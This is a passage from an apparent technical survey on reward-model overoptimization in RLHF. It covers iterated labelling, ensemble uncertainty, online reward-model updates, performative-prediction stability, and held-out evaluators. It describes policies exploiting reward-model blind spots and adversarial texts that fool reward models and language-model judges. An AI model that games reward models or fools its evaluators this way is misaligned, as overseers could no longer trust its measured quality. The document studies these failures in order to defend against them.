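Part of the advantage of keeping the comparisons from every round must come from the larger training set. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's model, which was trained on the same number. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' results on equal-sized datasets, although it rests on the one setting for which Wolf and colleagues had only four seeds. They did not try collecting all 4,000 labels at once on samples from the supervised model, which would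 have shown how much the repeated rounds add for the same number of labels.

Old comparisons may also help because a policy that restarts from the supervised model first writes answers like those from round one, then more extreme ones. A reward model trained only on the extreme answers could misjudge the earlier ones.

Combining the reward models from different rounds was less effective than training on all the comparisons. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights clearly improved on the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging scores and the worst-case rule gained the most of all the methods, and by the fourth round they nearly matched training on all the comparisons.

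Unlike the ensembles in the earlier sections, these have members trained on different data. Under the worst-case rule, a single round's model that has learned to penalize a flaw can lower the score of an answer with that flaw, even if all the other models still overrate it. But the first round's model was not trained on answers like the fourth round's, so it may underrate good ones. Larger models probably make fewer such mistakes, which could explain why they benefited more.

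The supervised model was the most robust starting point for each round. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Blending the weights gave steady improvement, particularly with the larger reward model, but runs that had badly overoptimized did not recover. Wolf and colleagues attribute these failures to the loss of variety in the outputs of policies that train for too long. The one-direction example suggests that this loss also affects the reward model, which learns almost nothing from comparisons between nearly identical answers. The drawback of restarting from the supervised model is that each policy has only its own 6,000 steps in which to improve and can't build on what earlier policies learned.

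A small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the proxy and gold scores and compared their distributions, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round the difference first shrank and then grew at high KL divergence, with the fastest growth in round one. The statistic can understate the problem, since two reward models may produce the same distribution of scores and still rank the answers differently.

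Even these results are optimistic, because the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the policies, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. They show only how well repeated rounds correct a reward model when the labels are right.

### The uncertainty estimate from round to round

In the one-direction example with unbiased labels, the uncertainty shrinks along with the error. No published study appears to have measured whether this holds for real uncertainty estimators over several rounds of RLHF. Wolf and colleagues tracked the reward models' scores but not the disagreement between them, and they didn't test an uncertainty penalty.

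The closest evidence comes from single rounds of RLHF. Zhai and colleagues plotted ensemble disagreement against the policy's KL divergence. In an ordinary ensemble, disagreement rose quickly up to 50 nats, which made it difficult to tell good answers from those of overoptimized policies, at roughly 50 to 100 nats. In an ensemble trained to have diverse members, disagreement rose more gradually and separated the two groups better. A second round of labels would change both the reward models and the policy, so we can't predict the result from these curves.

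In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether the predicted probabilities were calibrated, so that predictions of 70% came true about 70% of the time. The probabilities were calibrated, and more data improved them. Gleave and Irving also tested whether the variance between ensemble members was higher where the predictions were worse, which an uncertainty penalty requires. They measured this correlation on fixed sets of summaries, not on the answers of a policy trained against the ensemble. Good calibration on such a set therefore doesn't establish that a penalty will work in the next round.

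Some methods calibrate the uncertainty only once. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of scores, then adjusts the range's width on a separate calibration set so that it covers a chosen share of the observed rewards. The same reward model is used throughout policy training. The standard coverage guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the calibration set, which becomes less true as training continues. Iterated RLHF could renew the calibration set in every round.

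Each new batch of labels also lets developers test the old ensemble with little extra work. Before refitting, they can compare the ensemble's disagreement on the new answers with its mistakes about them. If the ensemble agreed on many comparisons that it got wrong, the policy has probably found second-order errors. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), which trains drones, uses a similar check. Before each retraining, it evaluates every ensemble member separately on the newly added preferences, as part of a procedure for resetting members. This shows which members are inaccurate, but not whether their disagreement would have given a warning. (The method also gives the policy a bonus, rather than a penalty, for visiting states where the members disagree, to encourage exploration.) The test misses any bias that the new labels share with the old ones, because the ensemble will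 appear both confident and correct.

### Which answers to label

People can label only a small fraction of a policy's output, so it matters which answers they label. The Gaussian example supports choosing the most uncertain ones. The first label in an unexplored direction cuts the variance from 1 to 1/2, while another label in a direction that already has twenty cuts it only from 1/21 to 1/22.

Early attempts to use ensemble disagreement to choose which clips to label had little success. Christiano and colleagues asked for labels on the clips where their ensemble disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues went back to random choice because the ensemble did not improve results and slowed down the updates.

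More recently, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reported a tenfold reduction in the labels needed to train 9-billion-parameter language models on simulated human choices. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the simulated rater compared the pair whose outcome was most disputed among 100 small networks sharing one reward model's features. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels that all came from the starting model's answers. The reduction reflects both this choice of pairs and the effect of updating the policy and the reward model after every batch. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

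*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) selects which prompts need outside labels. For each prompt, the policy generates 20 answers, and each member of an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are widely split, AERO sends a pair of answers to an outside annotator. Otherwise, the ensemble labels a pair. AERO trains the policy on both kinds of label but the ensemble only on the annotator's, so that the ensemble isn't trained on its own guesses.

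The table compares AERO with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to choose what to label, and with online DPO, which doesn't select what to label. Each cell gives the final win rate in AlpacaEval 2, followed by the number of outside labels. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare the policy's answers with a baseline's, and corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
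|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.9%, 64,000 | 14.2%, 45,300 | 15.3%, 31,500 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8%, 64,000 | 11.5%, 45,300 | 11.7%, 27,300 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5%, 38,400 | 44.4%, 27,300 | 44.4%, 18,300 |

AERO did at least as well as SEA with 30% to 40% fewer labels. A control run that sent the same share of prompts to the annotator, but chose them at random, did worse at every label budget, so the votes carried useful information. Afrin and Shihab propose a stricter control that also matches the prompts' initial scores, because an apparent benefit of disagreement might otherwise come from choosing harder prompts. The annotator in the AERO experiments was a reward model that never contradicted itself, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is noisier.

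AERO can save labels without preventing exploitation. Like ReQueST's search for disagreement, it would miss C in the first section's example, because all five ensemble members rank C above A. The ensemble itself would label C as the better answer, the policy would become more likely to produce it, and no person would see the mistake.

Choosing answers for their high predicted reward avoids the problem. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) select answers according to the estimated probability that each is the best, so an answer that every ensemble member ranks first is very likely to reach the annotator. They reported a substantial benefit for the reward model, but they kept the language model fixed and so did not test the method against a policy in training.

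Random sampling also works surprisingly well against exploitation, because an exploited flaw becomes common in the policy's output. If 30% of the answers contain the flaw, a random sample of 20 has less than a 0.1% chance of missing it. If only 1% contain it, the chance of missing it is 82%, but the flaw has done little damage at that point. Ibarz and colleagues similarly argue that annotators can correct a loophole as soon as it becomes a significant part of the agent's behaviour.

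Selecting pairs whose predicted scores are close is likely to miss large, confident errors far from the data the model has already learned from, because such errors are unlikely to produce close scores. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) confirms that a model ranks close-scoring pairs less accurately, so their labels should be informative, but these pairs also tend to lie closer to the data the model has already learned from.

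Researchers disagree about whether active selection is worth the trouble. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels its method needs and reports consistent gains over earlier methods in reward-model accuracy and best-of-n sampling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent advantage over random selection when a judge labelled the policy's answers during training. Its active method also made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. The method did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B. With one of the judges, that model's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, because some runs collapsed, but barely changed with active selection.

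The results disagree partly because the methods differ. Oh and colleagues selected the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, without using an ensemble. Their result is therefore evidence against one kind of active selection, but provides little evidence about AERO's.

### The price of a label

The cost of labels depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with the $25 they spent on computation. They halved the labelling rate each time the number of training steps doubled. Judging a long answer on a technical subject takes far more time and skill. *RLHF Deciphered* describes repeated human labelling as effective but expensive and slow.

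Each round also takes computation, because it trains a new reward model and then trains the policy again. In the small experiments of Wolf and colleagues, four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU for each seed and setting. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter rounds improve the policy more, but that retraining everything from scratch that often becomes impractical. Their own iterated version collected 25,600 labels per round.

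Developers can save money by having a language model or an existing reward model supply the labels, but the labels will carry that model's biases. One of the judges Oh and colleagues tested was DeBERTa, a small, older language model that they chose for its weakness. Policies trained on its labels often won more than 90% of its comparisons against the starting model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10 points. Stale data can't explain this failure, because DeBERTa labelled the policies' own answers throughout training.

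## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Between two rounds of iterated RLHF, a policy may train against the same reward model for thousands of steps, which gives it time to find and exploit an error. If developers instead update the reward model after every batch, they can in principle correct an exploited error within a few steps. But people can't label data as fast as the policy trains, so researchers have turned to programs and other models for the labels.

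Fresh labels alone don't make such a run stable. Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 simulated choices and found that earlier algorithms of this kind eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance. They prevented it by adding a small positive constant to the signals the policy learns from. Each signal is normally an answer's predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a pair in which one answer has a 70% chance gives signals of +0.2 and −0.2. A constant of 0.01, for example, would change these to +0.21 and −0.19. This fix didn't change how the reward model learned, so an outdated reward model was probably not the main cause of the collapse.

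### Cooper: labels from an answer checker

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, took their labels from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final result from a mathematical answer and compares it with a reference. On a test set, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 63% of all the correct answers because it often failed to parse unusual formats. Cooper therefore uses the checker to train a reward model, which can recognize correct answers in other formats. The reward model also sees the reference answer. Each training step works as follows:

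1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the reward model scores them.
2. Cooper picks one answer at random from those the checker accepts. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result, and tries again if the checker accepts the rewritten version. This is the negative example.
4. The policy learns to favour answers that scored above the average for their question.
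5. The reward model learns, through the Bradley–Terry loss, to score the positive example above the negative one. It skips questions that yielded no valid pair.

Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with two baselines, one that kept the same reward model fixed and one that used the checker's verdict directly as the reward. With Qwen 2.5 as the policy and a fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5. The table gives the reported accuracy on MATH500.

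| Policy | Before training | Checker only | Fixed reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.63% | 57.55% | 29.70% | 58.05% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 29.58% | 34.20% | 20.70% | 34.88% |

Updating the reward model evidently prevented the collapse, but how it did so is less clear. The negative examples are corrupted versions of correct answers, so Cooper never labels the policy's own high-scoring mistakes as wrong. The updates may have helped because the two examples in a pair share most of their style, so the reward model has to tell them apart by the result, and a policy gains less from a style that the model happens to score highly. The reward model's accuracy on its own benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout, so the benchmark didn't detect whatever change protected the model.

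Cooper depends on tasks with checkable answers, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. For such tasks, a developer could instead use the checker as the reward, which did almost as well in their experiments. Tasks such as counselling or fiction are harder because no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Open-ended tasks

A reward model can label the policy's answers itself and train on those labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SAVE, in which the reward model estimates the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. At every step, it trains on answers well above that average as good examples and answers well below it as bad ones. The required distance from the average shrinks as training goes on. SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with that reward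 model also improved.

However, SAVE uses no outside information, so it can reinforce an error. In the first section's example, the proxy rewards of A, B and C were 2.0, 4.0 and 3.5, which average about 3.2. Once the filter admits all three, SAVE labels the overrated B and C as good and A, the best response, as bad. The update then widens the gap between C and A. As with Adv-RM, benchmark accuracy is a poor test for such errors.

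*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Dynalize. Every five steps, Dynalize gives a separate language model 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores, and that model writes a penalty for any undesirable habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model checks every later answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the answer's score by 0.5 points. Dynalize drops a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

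On a counselling benchmark, the policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the policy trained with Dynalize peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the corresponding scores were 58.9 and 54.8 without Dynalize, and 62.1 and 60.5 with it. Dynalize reduced the decline without quite eliminating it. It also has to wait for a habit to appear. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose just as it did in ordinary training until a penalty for it took effect. (In ordinary training it reached about 60%, and almost every story in the creative writing run came to contain the word "galactic".)

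Baldo and colleagues then tested whether they could fix the counselling reward model permanently. They built about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer had none of the discovered habits and the rejected answer had at least one, added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, and retrained the reward model. A new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different habits. This is fairly direct evidence that correcting known errors leads policies to exploit other ones. But the preferred answers also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new comparisons may have reinforced its other errors.

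*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole scoring procedure every five steps, including the criteria, how a language model applies them and how the results combine into one reward. A designer program proposes several revisions, tests them on the same recent answers, and adopts one only if it corrects the fault without spoiling the other scores. In role-play, a policy trained this way scored 65.7, compared with 60.9 before training. Another policy, trained from the start with the final version of the procedure, scored only 60.6.

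The last result is the most interesting because the final version contained every correction EvoRS had made. Those corrections suited the policy that had prompted them, and a new policy could presumably go wrong in other ways. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same thing in Atari games when they trained new agents against frozen reward models.

### Reweighting old labels

Developers can also adapt the reward model without any new labels. A reward model of limited size can't fit all answers equally well, and ordinary training makes it most accurate on answers typical of the starting model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. A comparison of answers y₁ and y₂ gets the weight

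w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π_ref(y₁|x) · π_ref(y₂|x)]

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the starting model, which wrote the answers. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, their comparison counts six times. With unlimited data, the reweighted model becomes the best that its architecture allows on the current policy's answers.

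With limited data, a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, W, and whose sampling term shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If W doubles, keeping that term the same requires four times as many comparisons. They therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. This stabilizes training but leaves little of the correction.

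The method still performed well. After every 100,000 samples, it retrained the reward model and moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. In a separate single-seed comparison, PPO scored 59.6%, and moving the KL reference alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Much of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from its starting point, and the reweighting may have added only a few points.

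Retraining more often made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because they reset PPO's estimate of future reward each time the reward model changed, and the estimate then takes time to become accurate again. Reweighting also can't help if no old comparison contains an answer like C, because there is nothing to give more weight to.

### When retraining settles

Whenever a reward model learns from the policy's answers, the two form a loop. The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies such loops in general. In its example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants whom its model classifies as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

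Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using it. Retraining chooses

θ_next = the parameters that minimize the average loss on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under a condition on three constants:

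- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change. A change of size d in the parameters moves the distribution by at most εd.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss in any direction. It ensures that each fit has one clear minimum.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data.

Each refit multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges if ε < γ/β.

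Suppose θ is the number of points a reward model gives an answer for containing a list. When θ is 0, the policy uses lists only where they help, and a list is worth 1 point to annotators. As θ rises, the policy adds lists where they don't belong, and the average list is worth only 1 − aθ. If the reward model fits this average with a squared loss, γ/β is 1, the sensitivity is a, and

θ_next = 1 − aθ

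The table follows the refits from θ = 0.

| Refit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| a = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.49 | 1.59 |

With a = 0.5, the distance from the fixed point of 2/3 halves at each refit. With a = 1.2, the fixed point is about 0.45, but each refit lands on the other side of it, 1.2 times as far away. The reward model then alternates between rewarding lists too much and penalizing them, by larger and larger amounts.

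Smaller updates can calm the loop. If each update moves θ only halfway to the new fit, the case a = 1.2 goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and settles. This is one argument for adjusting a reward model gradually during a run instead of refitting it completely. (Perdomo and colleagues also prove convergence for gradient steps, but their general condition on the sensitivity is stricter than the one for complete refits.)

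Old data also help. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data does not react to the model, the factor εβ/γ shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If half the data are old answers in which a list is still worth 1, and a = 1.2, the next fit is 1 − 0.6θ, and repeated fits converge to 0.625. This may be one reason keeping the comparisons from every round worked well for Wolf and colleagues.

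### Why neural networks fall outside the theorem

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, but a network's loss usually has many equally good ones, because swapping two hidden units leaves the outputs unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. It may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues construct a case for each condition in which it doesn't.

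*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the loss to be strongly convex only in the network's predictions. In return, it needs a stricter limit on how the data respond to those predictions, and retraining may only get near a stable model. Even this version fits reward models poorly, because the data may react less when the loss has less curvature. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 0.25 when two answers score the same to 0.0066 when they differ by 5 points.

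Policies can also react very strongly to small changes in score. The optimal KL-penalized policy depends exponentially on the scores, so when τ is 0.01, raising one answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds against another by about 22,000. With best-of-n sampling, a tiny change in score can change which answer is selected. The theorem assumes that the data depend only on the current reward model, but in a single continuous run they also depend on what the policy learned from earlier versions.

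### Stable but inaccurate

Retraining can settle on the wrong reward. In the example with half the data old, the reward model settles at 0.625 points for a list, but the policy's current lists are worth only 1 − 1.2 × 0.625 = 0.25 points. The old data stopped the oscillation, but they also keep the reward model overrating the current lists.

Underestimates can persist for a different reason: the policy may never produce the answers that the reward model underrates. Suppose a reward model scores B and C correctly at 0.5 and 0.2 but gives A, whose true reward is 1.9, only 0.1. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer produces B, and every new label confirms B's score. It never produces A, so no label corrects A's score. Retraining helps correct overestimates because the policy tends to produce overrated answers, but it can miss an underrated answer unless the policy continues to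 explore.

Biased labels produce a stable error as well. If annotators overrate every list by 1 point and a is 0.5, each new fit is 2 − 0.5θ, and θ converges to 4/3 while the true worth of a list falls to 1/3. As in the one-direction example, such labels would shrink an uncertainty penalty but not the error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots.

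## Held-out gold evaluators

If a policy and a reward model adapt to each other, developers need a check from outside the loop. A held-out evaluator judges the policy's outputs, but its scores never serve as a training reward. It may be a group of people, a language model or a larger reward model. A typical check works as follows:

1. Before training, set aside some prompts and choose the judge.
2. Every few hundred steps, save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and have it answer the prompts.
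3. Compare the judge's average score with the proxy reward.
4. If the judge's score falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, stop training and return to the best earlier checkpoint.

In the first section's example, an accurate evaluator would score C at 0.2, and the developer could reject the policy that produces it. But the penalized score would be unchanged, so another policy trained on that score would end up at C again. Stopping training wouldn't help the policy find A either. The developer could repair the reward model by adding the evaluator's scores to its training data, but any errors in those scores would then carry over into the reward, and detecting them would require a different evaluator.

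### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization precisely requires far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimized policies against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

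Two simple curves fitted the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they are

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast overoptimization cancels it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and lose its entire gain by 25 nats.

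Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. It then predicted the gold score well for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. A developer cannot skip the evaluator by using such a curve to set one safe KL limit in advance for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

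They used the second curve to estimate the value of iterated RLHF as well. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with unchanged coefficients, their gains add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single round is βd log k, so each round after the second adds less than the one before. This agrees loosely with the diminishing gains that Wolf and colleagues later saw. However, their most robust design restarted each policy from the supervised model, which breaks the assumption that distances add up.

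Later studies used the same design with open models. Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, and Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-Nemotron 70B, a reward model ten times as large. Even simulated judging can take a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours of A100 processor time to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them. Wolf and colleagues used a small policy to limit compute, partly because Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected overoptimization. That finding is based on two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both larger than the policy Wolf and colleagues used.

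### What a simulated judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues note two sources of overoptimization. The reward model may differ from the labels, and the labels may differ from what people want. Their experimental design captures only the first. The second arose in an experiment with real human feedback, where a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Annotators had rewarded the appearance, so a gold model that reproduced their judgements exactly would also have counted this as success.

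Coste and colleagues added random label errors, which makes the design more realistic because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. But random errors, unlike a bias that annotators share, average out with enough data.

The gold model may also resemble the proxies too closely. In the original experiments, all of them used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep the results from carrying over to people. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate an answer, it counts as a good one. The measured overoptimization may therefore be too low, and finding out by how much would require human judgements.

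Bukharin and colleagues' work shows that this risk is real. Their attacker fooled three leading reward models, including Llama-Nemotron 70B, which was also their gold model. A policy could in principle have done well in their simulated tests by writing text that this model overrates. In their experiments with human preference data, it was one of three judges, and the other two, both language models, provide some protection against this.

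### Errors among the highest scores

Optimization selects the answers with the highest scores, so a reward model can have a low average error and still be unsafe to optimize. Suppose a reward model correctly scores 99% of a policy's answers between 0 and 3, but gives a 5 to the remaining 1%, which are worthless and should score 0. Its average error is 0.05 points, but every answer it scores above 3 is worthless. Best-of-64 sampling would select a worthless answer for 47% of prompts, and best-of-512 for 99%.

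An average over prompts can hide losses on a minority of them. A policy that improves by 0.5 points on 90% of prompts and gets worse by 3 points on the rest shows an average gain of 0.15. Detecting rare faults also requires a large sample. If 1% of answers have a serious flaw, it takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

When gold judgements are limited, it is better to use many of them on the answers with the highest proxy rewards and report those results separately. With an uncertainty penalty, the developer should check the answers with the highest penalized scores, r̂ − λu, because answers like C appear there. The share of these answers whose penalized score exceeds their gold score directly measures how often the uncertainty estimate is too low for the answers that optimization favors.

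The proxy and gold scores can only be compared on a common scale, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold model's preferences on a validation set.

### When judges disagree

A held-out judge can also have blind spots. Bukharin and colleagues used four people and two language models, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 405B, as judges to test whether their attacks on three leading reward models had worked. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. The table shows the success rate according to each judge.

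| Attacked reward model | People | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

All three judges agreed closely on the first and third reward models. On the second, Llama 405B missed most of the attacks that people caught, even though the typical attack was a long text with gibberish in the middle. The people judged 50 answers per method and the language models 128, so chance cannot explain the 59-point gap. The judging rules may explain some of it, because each language model judged every pair in both orders and its preference counted only if it was the same both times. The remaining 76% includes pairs on which Llama 405B was inconsistent as well as pairs where it preferred the attack.

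Llama 405B is also from the same family as the language model underlying Llama-Nemotron 70B, so the two may share weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they warn that language models used as judges can be fooled by the same examples as reward models.

The judges also differed about a policy that had simply trained too long on the reward model Llama-Nemotron 70B, a case closer to what a held-out evaluator would normally face. People judged its answers worse, contrary to the reward model's preference, in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek R1 and 3% for Llama 405B. A developer relying on either language model would have seen much less overoptimization than people did. For the other two reward models, the language models were not consistently more lenient than people, so a developer could not apply a fixed correction.

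### Choosing a checkpoint is optimization too

Even with an unbiased judge, the checkpoint that scores best will usually look better than it is. Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints of equal quality, and the evaluator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If individual answers' scores have a variance of 1, that precision takes 100 answers per checkpoint. The largest of the 20 errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the top checkpoint appears about 0.19 points better than it is. With 100 checkpoints, the average gap is about 0.25 points.

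The inflation is smaller if every checkpoint answers the same prompts, because part of the error is common to all of them and doesn't affect which one is chosen. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 checkpoints looks only about 0.13 better than it is.

Selection is still useful. If the checkpoints' true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner would appear 0.26 points better than the average checkpoint, and about half of that lead would be real. The developer should keep the winner but measure it again on new prompts before reporting its score.

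Bukharin and colleagues evaluated reward-model checkpoints every ten steps, chose among them using RewardBench, and then reported results on the same benchmark. The reported scores for both Adv-RM and ordinary training are therefore likely to be slightly too high.

New prompts remove only the inflation that comes from sampling error. Correcting a bias in the judge requires a different judge. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, selection will favour the checkpoint that writes the longest ones, and that checkpoint's score will stay high on any number of new prompts.

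### Reusing held-out prompts

The problem grows when developers use each result to decide what to try next. They might see a disappointing score, change the penalty weight λ, retrain and test on the same prompts again. After many rounds, the policy may suit those prompts without being better in general. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the ways analysts overfit to held-out data.

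Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits how much each check reveals. It starts from an estimate that the developer already has, usually the average score on the training set, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the same average on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold, return only the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with a little noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
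4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

As long as the estimates pass the checks against the held-out set, the developer learns almost nothing about the set and can't overfit to it. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the set if the number of failed checks grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues note that the initial estimate doesn't have to come from a training set. For RLHF, it could be the win rate the reward model predicts for a policy. Thresholdout would then raise an alarm when the judged win rate was clearly below the prediction. Once overoptimization has set in, nearly every later check would also use some of the budget, but a developer who stops at the first alarm needs only a budget of one.

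*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the participant's previous best by that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are, so the leaderboard reveals little about the held-out data.

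The Ladder identifies the best checkpoint so far, which is enough for early stopping. However, it can't distinguish a policy that has stopped improving from one that has collapsed, because it shows the previous best score for both.

The guarantees for these methods require many held-out prompts. The table shows how many the formulas require to estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The Ladder estimates only the best score, while the other methods estimate every score they return.

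| Method | 20 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, with all policies fixed in advance | 335 | 530 |
| New prompts for every check | 6,700 | 530,000 |
| Ladder with a margin of 0.05 | 33,000 | 50,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of one | 1.1 million | 1.7 million |

If the results don't influence which policies the developer trains, a few hundred prompts are enough. If they do, collecting new prompts for each of 20 checks requires far less data than either method, and the Ladder has an advantage only with hundreds of checks. These are worst-case guarantees, so both methods may work with much less data in practice. Ordinary reuse may also do less harm than the theory allows. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a Kaggle competition, the leaderboard was very close to Kaggle's own, because participants had overfitted little.

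Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that, in competitions with two classes, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten training runs that each have their own Ladder on the same prompts would presumably cause the same problem if the developers share their results.

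Both methods also assume that the held-out prompts are sampled independently from those the policy will face in use, and that the judge's score measures what the developer cares about. Neither corrects the judge's mistakes. With a million prompts, a developer could measure very precisely how many attacks Llama 405B detects, but the count would still leave out the attacks that Llama 405B misses.

### Keeping a judge in reserve

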